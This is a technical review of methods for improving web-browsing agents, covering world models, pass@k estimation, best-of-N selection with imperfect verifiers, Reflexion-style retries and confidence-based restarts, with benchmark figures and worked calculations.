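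Predicting the page that follows an action is difficult partly because most of the page stays the same. A page in Chae and colleagues' data takes about 4,000 tokens as an accessibility tree, and a model trained to reproduce all of it mostly learns to copy. They instead used software to list the elements that an action added, deleted or updated, and trained their world model to describe only those changes.

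*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* goes further and doesn't prescribe what the description should contain. During training, the world model describes the result of an action. A judge sees only that description and two real pages, one produced by that action and the other by a different action taken from the same starting page. The world model earns a reward if the judge picks the right page. The table shows how often the judge picked correctly on new examples. The last column gives the share of useful descriptions, calculated as 2 × accuracy − 1 on the assumption that the judge guesses whenever a description doesn't help.

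| World model | Judge picks the right page | Useful descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | None |
| Trained to write out the whole page | 47.8% | None |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.2% | 40% |
| Dreamer-7B | 74.5% | 49% |
| Trained with the judge | 80.8% | 62% |

By this estimate, even the best of these models failed to identify the result of an action in more than a third of cases. But the test is stricter than real use. GPT-4o scored no better than chance on it, yet its predictions seemed to help WebDreamer. This is probably because WebDreamer's value function receives the current page and task along with the description, while the judge in this test receives neither.

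The gain in completed tasks was larger than one might expect from these accuracies. On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a GPT-4o agent succeeded on 13.9% when it proposed one action per step, 21.8% when it chose among five, and 28.5% when it also had predictions from the model trained with the judge. The last increase is 11 tasks, about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are independent. The baseline was also very low. *WebOperator*'s simplest GPT-4o agent, which doesn't search either, solved 47.7% of the 155 tasks in that paper's version of the benchmark, and nobody has shown that predictions would add as much to an agent that starts that high.

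Some errors will remain however good the world model gets, because neither prediction nor longer reasoning can reveal facts that are only on the site, such as the price of the cheapest blanket.

For this reason, some researchers use world models for training instead. *WebSynthesis* (2025) notes that planning during a live task depends heavily on how realistic the predictions are, and runs MCTS inside a world model to produce practice attempts. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains agents by reinforcement learning on attempts made partly in predicted pages. In both, a wrong prediction spoils a training example rather than causing a real action, such as placing an order.

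During a live task, prediction is probably most useful just before an action that the agent can't undo. The agent can easily try scrolling or opening a category on the live site, and doing so gives reliable information. For a button that may submit an order, *WebOperator* suggests that a learned world model could predict the consequences more precisely than the paper's label-based check, though it would take more compute.

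## Independent attempts and the choice among them

An agent can avoid rewinding the browser by restarting the whole task. In best-of-N, it makes N attempts, each from a fresh copy of the starting state, and a verifier chooses one to submit. This works only if at least one attempt succeeds and the verifier chooses a successful one. The pass@k metric is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it measures only the first condition. In real use, the verifier has to choose without an oracle showing which attempts succeeded.

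### Estimating pass@k

If an agent completes a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since p is unknown, researchers make m attempts, with m at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose the agent tries to buy the blanket five times and succeeds twice. Five attempts form ten pairs, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 70%. One of the ten groups of three contains only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 90%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because there are only three failures and every group of four must include a success.

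Putting the observed rate of 40% into the first formula gives 64% for pass@2. This method gives estimates that are too low on average, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Counting groups is unbiased (right on average), since every pair is a fair trial of two attempts, but the estimate is still very noisy for a single task. An agent that failed three times out of five could easily fail four times in a row, despite the 100% estimate. Benchmarks therefore average the estimate over all their tasks.

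### What repeated attempts reach

Gupta and colleagues tested MolmoWeb-8B with this estimator, using five attempts per task. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) let an agent built mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 make up to ten attempts. The last column of the table shows what pass@k would be if every task had the benchmark's average success rate.

| Agent and benchmark | One attempt | k | pass@k | If all tasks were equally hard |
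|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb-8B, WebVoyager | 78.2% | 4 | 94.7% | 99.8% |
| MolmoWeb-8B, Online-Mind2Web | 35.3% | 4 | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Surfer 2, WebArena | 69.6% | 10 | 84.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Surfer 2, OSWorld | 60.1% | 5 | 72.0% | 99.0% |
| Surfer 2, OSWorld | 60.1% | 10 | 77.0% | Over 99.9% |

The gains are large, but every score is below the value in the last column because failures cluster on particular tasks. Surfer 2 failed all ten attempts on 15% of WebArena tasks.

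MolmoWeb's pass@4 scores are upper bounds on best-of-4 performance, because the judge that graded the attempts also picked the best one. A verifier without access to the grades would sometimes pick a failed attempt when another had succeeded.

Grading errors may also inflate these ceilings. WebJudge, which graded the Online-Mind2Web attempts, rejected 78% of failed attempts in one test by Rosset and colleagues. If its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of four failed attempts 63% of the time (1 − 0.78⁴). The errors are probably far from independent, but some of the rise from 35.3% to 60.5% may still come from failures that WebJudge wrongly accepted.

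Gupta and colleagues also compared running more attempts with allowing more steps in a single attempt. On WebVoyager, three attempts limited to 30 steps each reached 86.2%, compared with 78.2% for one attempt limited to 100 steps. They conclude that parallel attempts help far more than extra steps.

However, this comparison is biased toward the parallel attempts, because the 86.2% assumes perfect selection, which a single attempt doesn't need. The step limits are also a poor measure of the steps the agent took. If an agent finishes in 12 steps under either limit, three such attempts use 36.

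Repeated attempts need some randomness, or the agent would tend to do the same thing each time. Even in single attempts on WebVoyager, MolmoWeb scored 68.5% when it sampled among the likelier next tokens, compared with 61.4% when it always chose the most likely one. Without sampling, it tended to get stuck repeating a click or scroll that had already failed.

### Does training use up the benefit?

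OpenWebRL-4B still benefits from repeated attempts after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues report a pass@4 above 90% across the three live benchmarks, up from single-attempt rates of 64% to 74%. The agent also had a stronger pass@k curve than the untrained base model and the version trained only on demonstrations. These results suggest that reinforcement learning didn't raise the single-attempt rate just by making the agent repeat one favoured route, in which case further attempts would have added little.

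On Online-Mind2Web, four attempts eliminated at least 70% of OpenWebRL-4B's failures, compared with 39% of MolmoWeb-8B's. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning taught OpenWebRL-4B a wider range of workable strategies.

That may be true, but a high pass@4 is weak evidence for it. An agent with a better chance on each task gets a higher pass@4 even if it has only one strategy. On live websites, a new attempt can also succeed because a previously blocked page now loads. Four attempts also can't show whether the base model would catch up after fifty.

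### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

Now suppose the system has to choose without the oracle. It makes up to N attempts, one after another, and submits the first that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits the last one. With an agent that succeeds at rate s, the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt is

A = s·TPR + (1 − s)(1 − TNR),

and the chance that an accepted attempt is correct, the verifier's precision, is s·TPR / A. The system submits the last attempt whatever the verifier makes of it, so the success rate with N attempts is

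S(N) = [1 − (1 − A)ᴺ⁻¹] · (s·TPR / A) + (1 − A)ᴺ⁻¹ · s.

The first term covers the cases where the verifier accepts one of the first N − 1 attempts, and the second covers the rest.

The VisualWebArena agent that Andrade and colleagues studied succeeded on 47% of tasks. Their ordinary verifier had a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 47%, so the share of attempts it accepted was A = 0.423 + 0.281 = 0.704, and its precision was 0.423/0.704, or 60%. If the agent makes a second, independent attempt whenever the verifier rejects the first, its success rate rises to 0.423 + 0.296 × 0.47, or 56%. With self-grounded verification (SGV), the true positive rate was 84% and the true negative rate was 71%.

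The table extends this to more attempts. Its values are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that the attempts are independent, all tasks are equally hard, and the verifier's error rates are the same on every task.

| Attempts allowed | Ordinary verifier | SGV | Oracle (pass@N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 56% | 61% | 72% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% | 85% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | 92% |
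| Unlimited | 60% | 72% | 100% |

With the ordinary verifier, no number of attempts can raise success above 60%, because 40% of what it accepts is wrong. SGV raises that limit to 72%, about what an oracle would achieve with two attempts.

For two attempts, the formula simplifies to a gain of s(1 − s)(TPR + TNR − 1). A verifier that accepts at random has TPR + TNR = 1, so it gives no gain. The second attempt helps most when the agent succeeds about half the time, because a weak agent rarely succeeds on the second attempt either, and a strong one usually succeeds on the first.

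With unlimited attempts, the verifier's contribution depends on the ratio TPR / (1 − TNR), so rejecting failures becomes much more important. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that inspects the computer after an attempt, reading files and databases as well as the screen. On OSWorld, it accepted 71.3% of successes and rejected 86.1% of failures. For an agent with 47% success, those rates would give 61% with two attempts and 82% with unlimited attempts. The two-attempt figure is about the same as SGV's. Sun and colleagues didn't test the verifier as a selector, and a real shop wouldn't give it access to its database.

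Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the general argument for coding tasks, where unit tests act as the verifier. If the tests sometimes pass a wrong program, generating more programs doesn't make the tests stricter. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a system that submits nothing when the verifier rejects every attempt. Under the assumptions above, this system's success rate has the same ceiling, the verifier's precision, but it can be lower with few attempts. With one attempt and the ordinary verifier, the system would succeed 42% of the time instead of 47%.

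Iyengar measured this loss on a set of software-repair tasks, where filtering a single attempt lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%. Submitting nothing may still be better for a web agent if placing a wrong order is worse than placing none.

### How real tasks depart from the calculation

The pass@k results show that the assumption of equal difficulty is wrong. Suppose instead that the agent can never complete 30% of the tasks and is equally likely to complete each of the others, with its average success rate across all tasks still at 47%. The ceiling then falls from 60% to 54% with the ordinary verifier and from 72% to 60% with SGV, and pass@2 falls from 72% to 62%.

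Differences in the verifier's accuracy across tasks can instead raise the ceiling. If the ordinary verifier caught every failure on 47% of the tasks and none on the rest, its average true negative rate would still be 47%, but the ceiling would rise from 60% to about 71%. This is because repeated attempts would eventually succeed on every task in the first group.

In practice, verifier accuracy varies with difficulty, and predictions based on average rates can be badly wrong. Iyengar used average rates to predict how much nine judge calls per answer would add over one call on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. With 64 answers to choose from, the predicted gain was 10.0 points and the actual gain was 4.8. When the gain was instead calculated for each question from its own judge error rates and then averaged, the prediction was 4.6.

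Uneven difficulty also makes late acceptances less trustworthy. The tasks that remain after several rejections are mostly ones the agent can't do, so any attempt the verifier then accepts is more likely to be a failure. This helps explain why Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 when wrong answers carried a penalty.

### Comparing attempts with each other

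A verifier can score every attempt instead of accepting or rejecting each one, and the system can submit the highest-scoring one, as Koh and colleagues did when they reranked whole attempts. The ceiling then depends on how often the top-scoring attempts are correct, which may be more or less often than accepted attempts in general. In Iyengar's data, choosing by one combined score reached 86% to 93% on a set of maths problems, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting with judges. On GPQA, choosing by the same score reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

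A verifier can also evaluate all the attempts at once. *ReasoningBank* (2025) puts all N attempts into one prompt and asks a model to pick the best. However, a prompt containing ten browsing attempts may include hundreds of screenshots.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, summarize each attempt before choosing among them. For each step, a model receives the action and the screenshots before and after it, with a close-up of where the agent clicked, and writes down what changed. The system joins these notes into a "behavior narrative" and adds the first and last screenshots. Another model then receives all the narratives and chooses among the attempts in a multiple-choice question.

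On 361 OSWorld tasks, Behavior Judge raised a GPT-5 agent's success rate from an average of 62.6% to 69.9% by choosing among ten attempts. The standard error of a single score is about 2.5 points, so the gain is probably real. With GPT-5 Mini, success rose from 49.8% to 60.2%.

An adapted WebJudge scored each of the same GPT-5 Mini attempts separately from 1 to 5 and reached only 50.4%, hardly better than choosing at random. Ties probably contributed, since ten attempts had only five possible scores and the system broke ties at random. Comparing all ten attempts using a few screenshots from each gave 56.0%, and using narratives raised this to 60.2%. Comparing the attempts seems to have helped at least as much as describing them well, although WebJudge also received different information.

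Behavior Judge captured a little over 40% of the possible gain from selection. The ten GPT-5 attempts included both successes and failures on 159 of the 361 tasks, and the judge picked a success on 78.4% of those 159. Based on the reported averages, a random choice would have picked a success on about 62% of them, and pass@10 across all 361 tasks would be about 79%. Compared with random choice, the judge therefore raised the overall success rate by 7.3 of the roughly 17 percentage points available.

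The researchers then reviewed by hand the choices that the benchmark had marked wrong, which raised accuracy on the 159 tasks to 92.8%. OSWorld's grading scripts often accept only one way to do a task. But reviewing just the choices marked wrong can only raise the score, because it misses any failures that the scripts wrongly accepted.

Most of the remaining mistakes came from narratives that misdescribed the screen, for example by omitting a minus sign. In four cases, the agent's clicks overwrote work it had already done correctly with code. The judge preferred these attempts because their narratives described more activity than those of attempts that did everything in one step.

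Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also mixed models, using four attempts in total for each row:

| Models making the attempts | Chosen attempt succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 Mini | 68.4% | 80.5% |

The four-model mix has the highest pass@4 but does worse than Opus 4.5 alone when the judge has to choose an attempt. A weaker model sometimes completes a task that the others fail, but it also adds more failures that the judge may pick. The two-model mix leads Opus 4.5 by only six tasks, so the benefit of mixing is uncertain.

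Their step-budget experiment compares many attempts with one more fairly than MolmoWeb's does, because the selector had no access to the grade. Four attempts with a combined limit of 200 steps beat a single attempt limited to 100 steps by 4.25 points. At small budgets, a single attempt did best because splitting the steps left each attempt too few to finish.

Evidence from other kinds of agents also suggests that it is hard to pick out a good attempt. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of research agents were less accurate when they had to find one good attempt among several flawed ones than when they compared a single pair. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a random guess is right half the time with two candidates and at most a fifth of the time with five or more.

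*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) simulated selection by choosing at random among stored attempts that a judge had passed. With ten attempts, the best judge raised success by 22.6 points to 45.5%, but using GPT-5.2 as the judge left success slightly below the single-attempt rate. The test covered only 14 tasks, so the size of these differences is very uncertain.

When the task is to find information, a system can also take the most common answer across its attempts. For search agents, *TRACE* (2026) links attempts that retrieved the same evidence and uses those links to choose among the answers, which consistently beat plain voting. Neither method is easy to apply to a task like buying a blanket, where the result is a change in the shop's state and there may be no written answer to compare.

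### Several attempts on one account

All these experiments need attempts that don't affect each other. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran each attempt in its own virtual machine, but they note that separate machines don't help if the attempts share an email account, cloud storage or a shopping cart. For example, two agents working in parallel could each add a blanket to the same cart, and both could then fail because the cart holds two.

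Making the attempts one at a time and stopping at the first accepted one avoids many duplicates and saves computation. In Iyengar's programming experiments, this rule was as successful as making a fixed number of attempts and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

But the verifier sometimes rejects a correct attempt, and then the agent may order the blanket again. With a 47% success rate and a true positive rate of 90%, a duplicate order could happen on about 5% of tasks (0.47 × 0.10). With SGV, which is stricter, it could happen on about 8%. Stopping each attempt just before the final click would prevent duplicates, but the verifier would then have to choose among orders that the agent hadn't yet placed.

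## Retries guided by a verifier's feedback

An agent that makes independent attempts can't use what it learned in earlier ones. For example, if one attempt discovers that sorting by price is the only way to find the cheapest blanket, the next attempt has to discover it again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) proposed *Reflexion*, a loop that starts each new attempt with notes on the failed ones.

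### The Reflexion loop

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. If it accepts, the loop ends.
3. If it rejects, a model reads the attempt and the verdict, then writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The system resets the environment and adds the reflection to the prompt, and the agent starts again from the beginning.

The memory of past attempts is ordinary text, and Shinn and colleagues keep only the last one to three reflections to limit the prompt's length. Writing the reflection is the hard part, because the verdict may be a single word and the model has to work out which of ten or more actions caused the failure.

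Shinn and colleagues tested the loop on 134 household chores in a text game called ALFWorld. The evaluator could be a simple rule under which an attempt failed if the agent kept getting the same response to the same action or took more than 30 actions. The agent eventually completed 130 of the chores with reflections, whereas restarting without them stopped helping after six or seven trials.

In one chore, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from the desk that held the lamp, then went to a different desk and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent attributed the failure to the order in which it had looked for the two objects. That diagnosis is doubtful, because the agent also took the mug first on its successful second attempt. But it had also noted which desk the lamp was on, which was enough for the retry to succeed.

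The loop failed on WebShop, a simulated shop and the task closest to web browsing. On 100 requests, the agent showed no sign of improving after four trials, and its reflections weren't helpful. Shinn and colleagues think the shop's search engine required more varied queries than the agent came up with. The test used models from 2023, so it is weak evidence of what current models would write.

### Two reflections on one failed attempt

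Andrade and colleagues show an attempt to buy a red blanket in which the agent put the first search result in the basket and stopped, without comparing prices or placing the order.

In this version of the loop, the model that made the attempt also reflects on it. The prompt contains the screenshots and actions, the verifier's verdict and any earlier reflections. The model has to suggest possible reasons for the outcome before it gives advice, because it otherwise tends to approve of what it did.

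A useful reflection might be: "The first search result isn't always the cheapest. Open the Blankets & Throws category, sort by price, check the colour, and continue until the order confirmation appears." It covers both mistakes and still works when the agent starts again from the homepage. This example and the misleading one below are invented.

A lesson such as "The search was too broad. Search for 'cheap red blanket' and click [38] to add it" would mislead the agent. It would again take the first result and stop at the basket. The number 38 may also refer to a different element on the next attempt. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) guards against this last problem by instructing the model to leave element numbers out of its lessons and describe how to find an element by its role and name.

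A verifier's verdict can be right even when its explanation is incomplete. With self-grounded verification (SGV), the verifier rejected this attempt, but its reasoning didn't mention that the agent hadn't checked out. A reflection based on that reasoning alone would lead the agent to add the right blanket to the basket without completing the purchase.

A bad reflection can be worse than none because it stays in the prompt and influences the next attempt. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, if a retry that uses the learned lesson fails, the system removes the lesson and tries once more, telling the agent only that its earlier answer was wrong.

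### The first evaluator-driven retries on WebArena

In their question-answering experiments, Shinn and colleagues used the benchmark's own answers to decide when to retry. Pan and colleagues used a model as the evaluator instead and ran the loop on WebArena. Their agent, GPT-4 reading the page as text, succeeded on 15.6% of tasks without retries. It was allowed up to three rounds of reflection. The loop used the evaluator's verdict but discarded its written explanation.

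The success rate rose by 29% in relative terms when GPT-4V was the evaluator, and by 16% when the evaluator combined an open captioning model with the language model Mixtral. GPT-4V agreed with the oracle on 80.6% of attempts, and the open captioning model with Mixtral agreed on 74.4%. The absolute gains were about 4.5 and 2.5 percentage points, or 37 and 20 of the 812 tasks. If the retries changed the outcome of 100 tasks, the standard error of the net change would be 10 tasks, so the larger gain would be convincing and the smaller one borderline.

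Pan and colleagues also ran the loop with the oracle as the evaluator, to find the most that better evaluation could add. More accurate evaluators generally gave larger gains, but the captioner combined with GPT-4, which agreed with the oracle most often (on 82.1% of attempts), gave no larger gain than GPT-4V.

### What each kind of mistake costs

If the verifier accepts an attempt that put the wrong blanket in the basket, the loop ends and the user is no better off than without a verifier. If it rejects a correct purchase, the agent has to explain a failure that didn't happen, start again, and succeed a second time while trying to do something different.

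Pan and colleagues found in a preliminary study that a retry after a false rejection nearly always failed, and concluded that false rejections hurt more than false acceptances. Shinn and colleagues argue the opposite for programming. There, the working program is still in the prompt, so the model can identify the test as wrong and keep its code.

Their own results don't fully support this. On the Python benchmark MBPP, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% of GPT-4 alone. Needless rewrites may well have broken some correct programs, since 59% of the programs that failed the model's self-written tests were correct. False acceptances can't explain the drop, because the model would have submitted the same programs without the loop.

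The trade-off depends on two probabilities. Let f be the chance that a retry repairs a failure, and k the chance that a retry repeats a success. For an agent with success rate s, one round of retries changes the success rate by

(1 − s)·TNR·f − s·(1 − TPR)·(1 − k).

A false acceptance therefore gives up f, and a false rejection gives up 1 − k.

Azam, Vempaty and Jagmohan (2025) provide rough values for both in *Reflection-Based Memory For Web navigation Agents*. They had a GPT-4o agent redo 70 WebArena tasks with notes on its first attempt. On tasks it had failed, notes from the failure raised its success rate by 20 points. On tasks it had completed, it succeeded again only 84% of the time with the best kinds of notes. With f at about 0.20 and 1 − k at about 0.16, the two mistakes would lower the success rate by roughly the same amount.

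However, the agent in that experiment read notes that correctly recorded its success. After a false rejection, the agent reads that it failed, and both Pan and Andrade ask it in their reflection prompts to think differently from last time. The real value of k is therefore probably below 84%. This supports the direction of the effect that Pan and colleagues describe, but not their wording "nearly always".

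Redoing all 70 tasks raised the overall success rate by only 5 points, or three or four tasks. Most of a verifier's value in this loop comes from preventing retries of tasks that had already succeeded.

### Three rounds on VisualWebArena

Andrade and colleagues ran the loop on VisualWebArena with three judges. After three rounds, the oracle had raised the success rate by up to 21 points and SGV by up to 10.4. With the ordinary verifier, the agent soon stopped improving and gained very little.

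The verifiers' error rates explain much of this gap. A task that keeps failing gets a third retry only if the verifier rejects three failed attempts in a row. At the average rejection rates measured earlier, this happens 10% of the time with the ordinary verifier (0.47³), 36% with SGV (0.71³) and always with the oracle.

The table extends this to the whole loop, starting from a 47% success rate. It takes k = 84% from the experiment by Azam and colleagues and sets f at 15.5%, the value that reproduces the oracle's 21 points. It assumes that all failures are equally easy to repair.

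| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Calculated gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verifier | 90% | 47% | 5 points | Very little |
| SGV | 84% | 71% | 10 points | Up to 10.4 points |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% | 21 points (by design) | Up to 21 points |

The calculation is about right for SGV but overestimates the ordinary verifier. The ordinary verifier catches long, aimless attempts more often than short, plausible ones, which may explain the difference. The plausible ones are probably the easiest to repair, since they may lack only a price comparison or a final click. The verifier would then trigger retries on hopeless attempts and accept ones that were nearly right. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

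### Reflection or just another try?

Some of the 21-point gain with the oracle comes from retrying rather than from the reflections. An agent that starts again without reflecting sometimes succeeds by chance, and if an oracle stopped it as soon as it succeeded, its success rate would follow pass@k. The VisualWebArena experiment compares judges, so it can't separate the effect of reflection from the effect of retrying.

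*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain rerun, a rerun after self-reflection, and a rerun with advice from a separate critic. The comparison used 536 failed attempts at hard WebArena tasks and AssistantBench by three multi-agent systems, in which several models share the work. Each method had up to three tries, and the benchmark's grader stopped it at the first success. The best result was 37 repaired failures (6.9%), and neither reflection nor the critic beat the plain rerun.

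This suggests caution about retries, but it doesn't quite test Reflexion, because the self-reflection method gave the systems only their failed final output, whereas Reflexion provides the whole attempt. An agent that sees only a wrong price, for example, can't tell which page it misread. The models also ran at temperature 0, which reduces the variation between reruns, though about a third of the reruns still didn't reproduce the original failure.

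Advice at the point of failure worked better. Luan and colleagues replayed each recorded attempt up to a suspicious step, added evidence about what was going wrong there, and let the system continue live. Intervening once in this way repaired 108 of the failures (20.15%). The method keeps the correct early steps, much as tree search does, and the model doesn't have to guess which step to change. But the replay uses recorded responses, so it is valid only if the website's real state matches them when the live part begins.

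### Feedback when the agent tries to stop

A system can also give feedback without restarting. On VisualWebArena, Andrade and colleagues ran the verifier whenever the agent issued its stop command. If the verifier judged the task incomplete, they added its written feedback to the agent's prompt, and the agent continued from the current page. The agent could take at most 30 steps in total.

| Agent | Success | Tokens |
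|---|---|---|
| Alone | 45% | 1× |
| With the ordinary verifier | 46% | 1.5× |
| With SGV | 54% | 2.2× |

These are averages over three runs of the full benchmark. The 9-point gain with SGV is far larger than the noise. The ordinary verifier used 50% more tokens, but the difference it made could be due to chance, because it approved flawed work on 30% of all tasks and so gave no feedback on how to fix it.

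With SGV, feedback turned about 10% of tasks from failure into success. The verifier also wrongly rejected correct work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still succeeded on most of these (6.6% of all tasks) and failed on only 0.8%. About one false rejection in nine therefore ended in failure, whereas Pan and colleagues found that almost every one did when the agent restarted from scratch. The two studies used different agents, but continuing also leaves the agent with less to redo. In a shopping task, for example, an agent that continues still has the right page open and the right blanket in the basket, and often only has to confirm them, while an agent that restarts has to find the blanket again.

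In one example, the agent was asked for the engine hours of a red boat and answered correctly from the first page. The verifier sent it back twice, first to search for the boat and then to open the listing, and the agent gave the same answer each time. The extra steps wasted tokens but left the answer correct. In a worse case, the user would have accepted an answer for either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the verifier required the cheapest option across both. The agent couldn't navigate back to Ohio and ran out of steps.

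The agent also often fails after correct feedback. At SGV's average error rates, the verifier should catch failures on about 38% of tasks, which implies that the agent repaired only about a quarter of those failures. In one task, the verifier rightly told the agent to calculate the shipping cost before writing a review, but the agent then took a series of bad actions and never recovered. A weaker agent gained less overall, going from 36% to 40% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as both agent and verifier.

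The retry loop may not use much more compute than this. In the calculation above, the loop with SGV makes about 0.9 extra attempts per task, because most tasks leave it early. The clearer advantage of continuing is that it doesn't require a reset.

Checking before the end of a task might help when the agent can damage its own work, for example by deleting a file. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, SGV raised success from 21.7% to 24.9% when it checked only at the end and to 26.5% when it checked every five steps. On VisualWebArena, success was 54.0% and 54.9%, respectively. Both differences between the two schedules are small enough to be due to chance.

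### Restarts triggered by low confidence

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own stated confidence instead of a separate verifier. The agent answers hard research questions with search and page-reading tools, and ends each attempt with an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the agent tries again, for up to ten attempts in total. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the system returns the answer with the highest confidence.

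The stated confidence is far too high. Answers with a confidence of 90 to 94 were right at most 53% of the time. But it is still useful for ranking answers, since accuracy was close to zero below a confidence of 70. Ou and colleagues therefore set the threshold on separate practice questions, picking the lowest value at which the accepted answers are more accurate than the average by a chosen percentage.

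The table compares three ways of retrying: starting from scratch, starting with a summary of the last attempt, and starting with a list of earlier answers to avoid. It gives accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, and on its Chinese counterpart, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b, English | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, English | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
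|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 51.1% |
| Majority vote of 10 | 47.5% (10) | 50.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) | 59.9% (10) |
| Retry from scratch | 52.1% (3.8) | 51.6% (2.3) | 41.3% (5.7) | 59.2% (3.4) |
| Retry with a summary | 48.7% (3.3) | 49.2% (2.1) | 40.1% (5.6) | 53.4% (3.7) |
| Retry avoiding earlier answers | 54.5% (3.9) | 54.0% (2.4) | 41.8% (5.7) | 54.3% (3.7) |
| At least one of 10 right | 70.3% | 74.7% | 68.6% | 82.0% |

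Retrying from scratch matched or beat a vote over ten attempts in three of the four columns, using roughly a quarter to a half as many attempts, and came within a point in the other. It needed fewer attempts because it stopped early on questions where the first answer was already good.

Retries with a summary did worse than retries from scratch in all four columns. The agents took far fewer steps when they had a summary, so they may have relied on a failed attempt's conclusions instead of looking again. A misleading reflection carries the same risk on a smaller scale.

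Forbidding earlier answers improved results in three columns and lowered them by about 5 points in the last. DeepSeek-V3.1's first attempts were correct most often in that last column, so more of the answers it had to avoid were probably correct. When a correct answer is rejected for low confidence, the model can almost never recover, because it is told not to give that answer again.

A stricter threshold raised accuracy but required more attempts, and most of the benefit came from the first tightening. These attempts don't change anything on a website, so the method is safe to repeat.

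A method that relies on the agent reporting low confidence would be harder to use for shopping, because an agent that wrongly believes its order went through has no reason to report it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks to make them harder and sorted 1,841 failures by cause. In about 62% of them, the agent had trusted a misleading sign of success.

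### What a retry needs on a live site

Reflexion assumes that every attempt begins in the same state, but on a live shopping site nobody resets the user's account between attempts. The agent must therefore begin each retry by checking the basket and order history and removing what the last attempt left behind.

When an action such as a purchase can't be undone, the verifier should check the work before the final click, while feedback can still change the order. If the agent has already clicked, the system needs to find out what happened before it retries. The web verifier by Sun and colleagues can inspect the browser after an attempt, but its instructions forbid it to create, edit, send or purchase anything. A similar check could find a completed order and prevent a duplicate, although a prompt instruction is a weaker safeguard than software that blocks these actions.

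Retrying is especially risky on slow pages. Among the failures sorted by cause, repeated retries accounted for 21 of the 84 (25%) on tasks that required patience, compared with about 7% overall. The agents had apparently mistaken a slow response for a failed one. On a real checkout page, clicking "Place order" again could buy the same item twice.

Partial feedback can also cause side effects. In one VisualWebArena task, the verifier detected that the agent hadn't submitted a required comment, but missed that it had miscounted the keys in a picture and was commenting in the wrong place. Telling the agent to finish in such a case only leads it to publish the wrong comment.

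Retries are easier to justify when the task only reads pages and software can check the result. *BaRA* (2026), an agent that collects data from live sites, must handle pop-ups, changing layouts and pages that don't load properly. After a failed or incomplete attempt, a model uses the history and partial output to rewrite the instruction for the next attempt. Simple rules then check, for example, that a collected link appeared on the page and that the file can be downloaded.

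The reflection must also identify an error that the agent can fix. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 attempts by a small agent on Online-Mind2Web. In 9%, the agent ran into a CAPTCHA or another access wall and correctly recognised it. A retry with better advice would probably meet the same wall. In 29%, the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same, which looks like a mistake that feedback should correct.

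On ten tasks where the agent had stalled, *WebFovea* (2026) added a note whenever an action produced no detectable change. The agent acknowledged the notes in its reasoning but kept repeating the action. It completed none of the ten tasks and used the same 400 steps in total as before. The researchers concluded that the software running the agent has to enforce limits on such repetition itself.

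## Cost, stronger base models and the reliability of the measurements

On VisualWebArena, a plain agent with a newer model beats two older search agents, apparently at a fraction of the cost. Andrade and colleagues give this comparison, with tokens as a multiple of what a plain agent uses:

| Agent | Model | Success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first search | GPT-4o | 29% | 4.9× |
| Reflective Monte Carlo tree search | GPT-4o | 34% | 9.3× |
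| Later agent, no search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 1× |
| Later agent with verifier feedback (SGV) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 2.2× |
| People | – | 89% | – |

The obvious reading is that a better model makes search unnecessary. But the model isn't the only thing that differs between the rows.

The token multiples may not be relative to the same baseline. The search agents' scores on each site match those in *ExACT*, so their multiples probably come from there too and are relative to a plain GPT-4o attempt. The later agent's multiples are relative to its own single attempt, which could use more or fewer tokens than the GPT-4o attempt.

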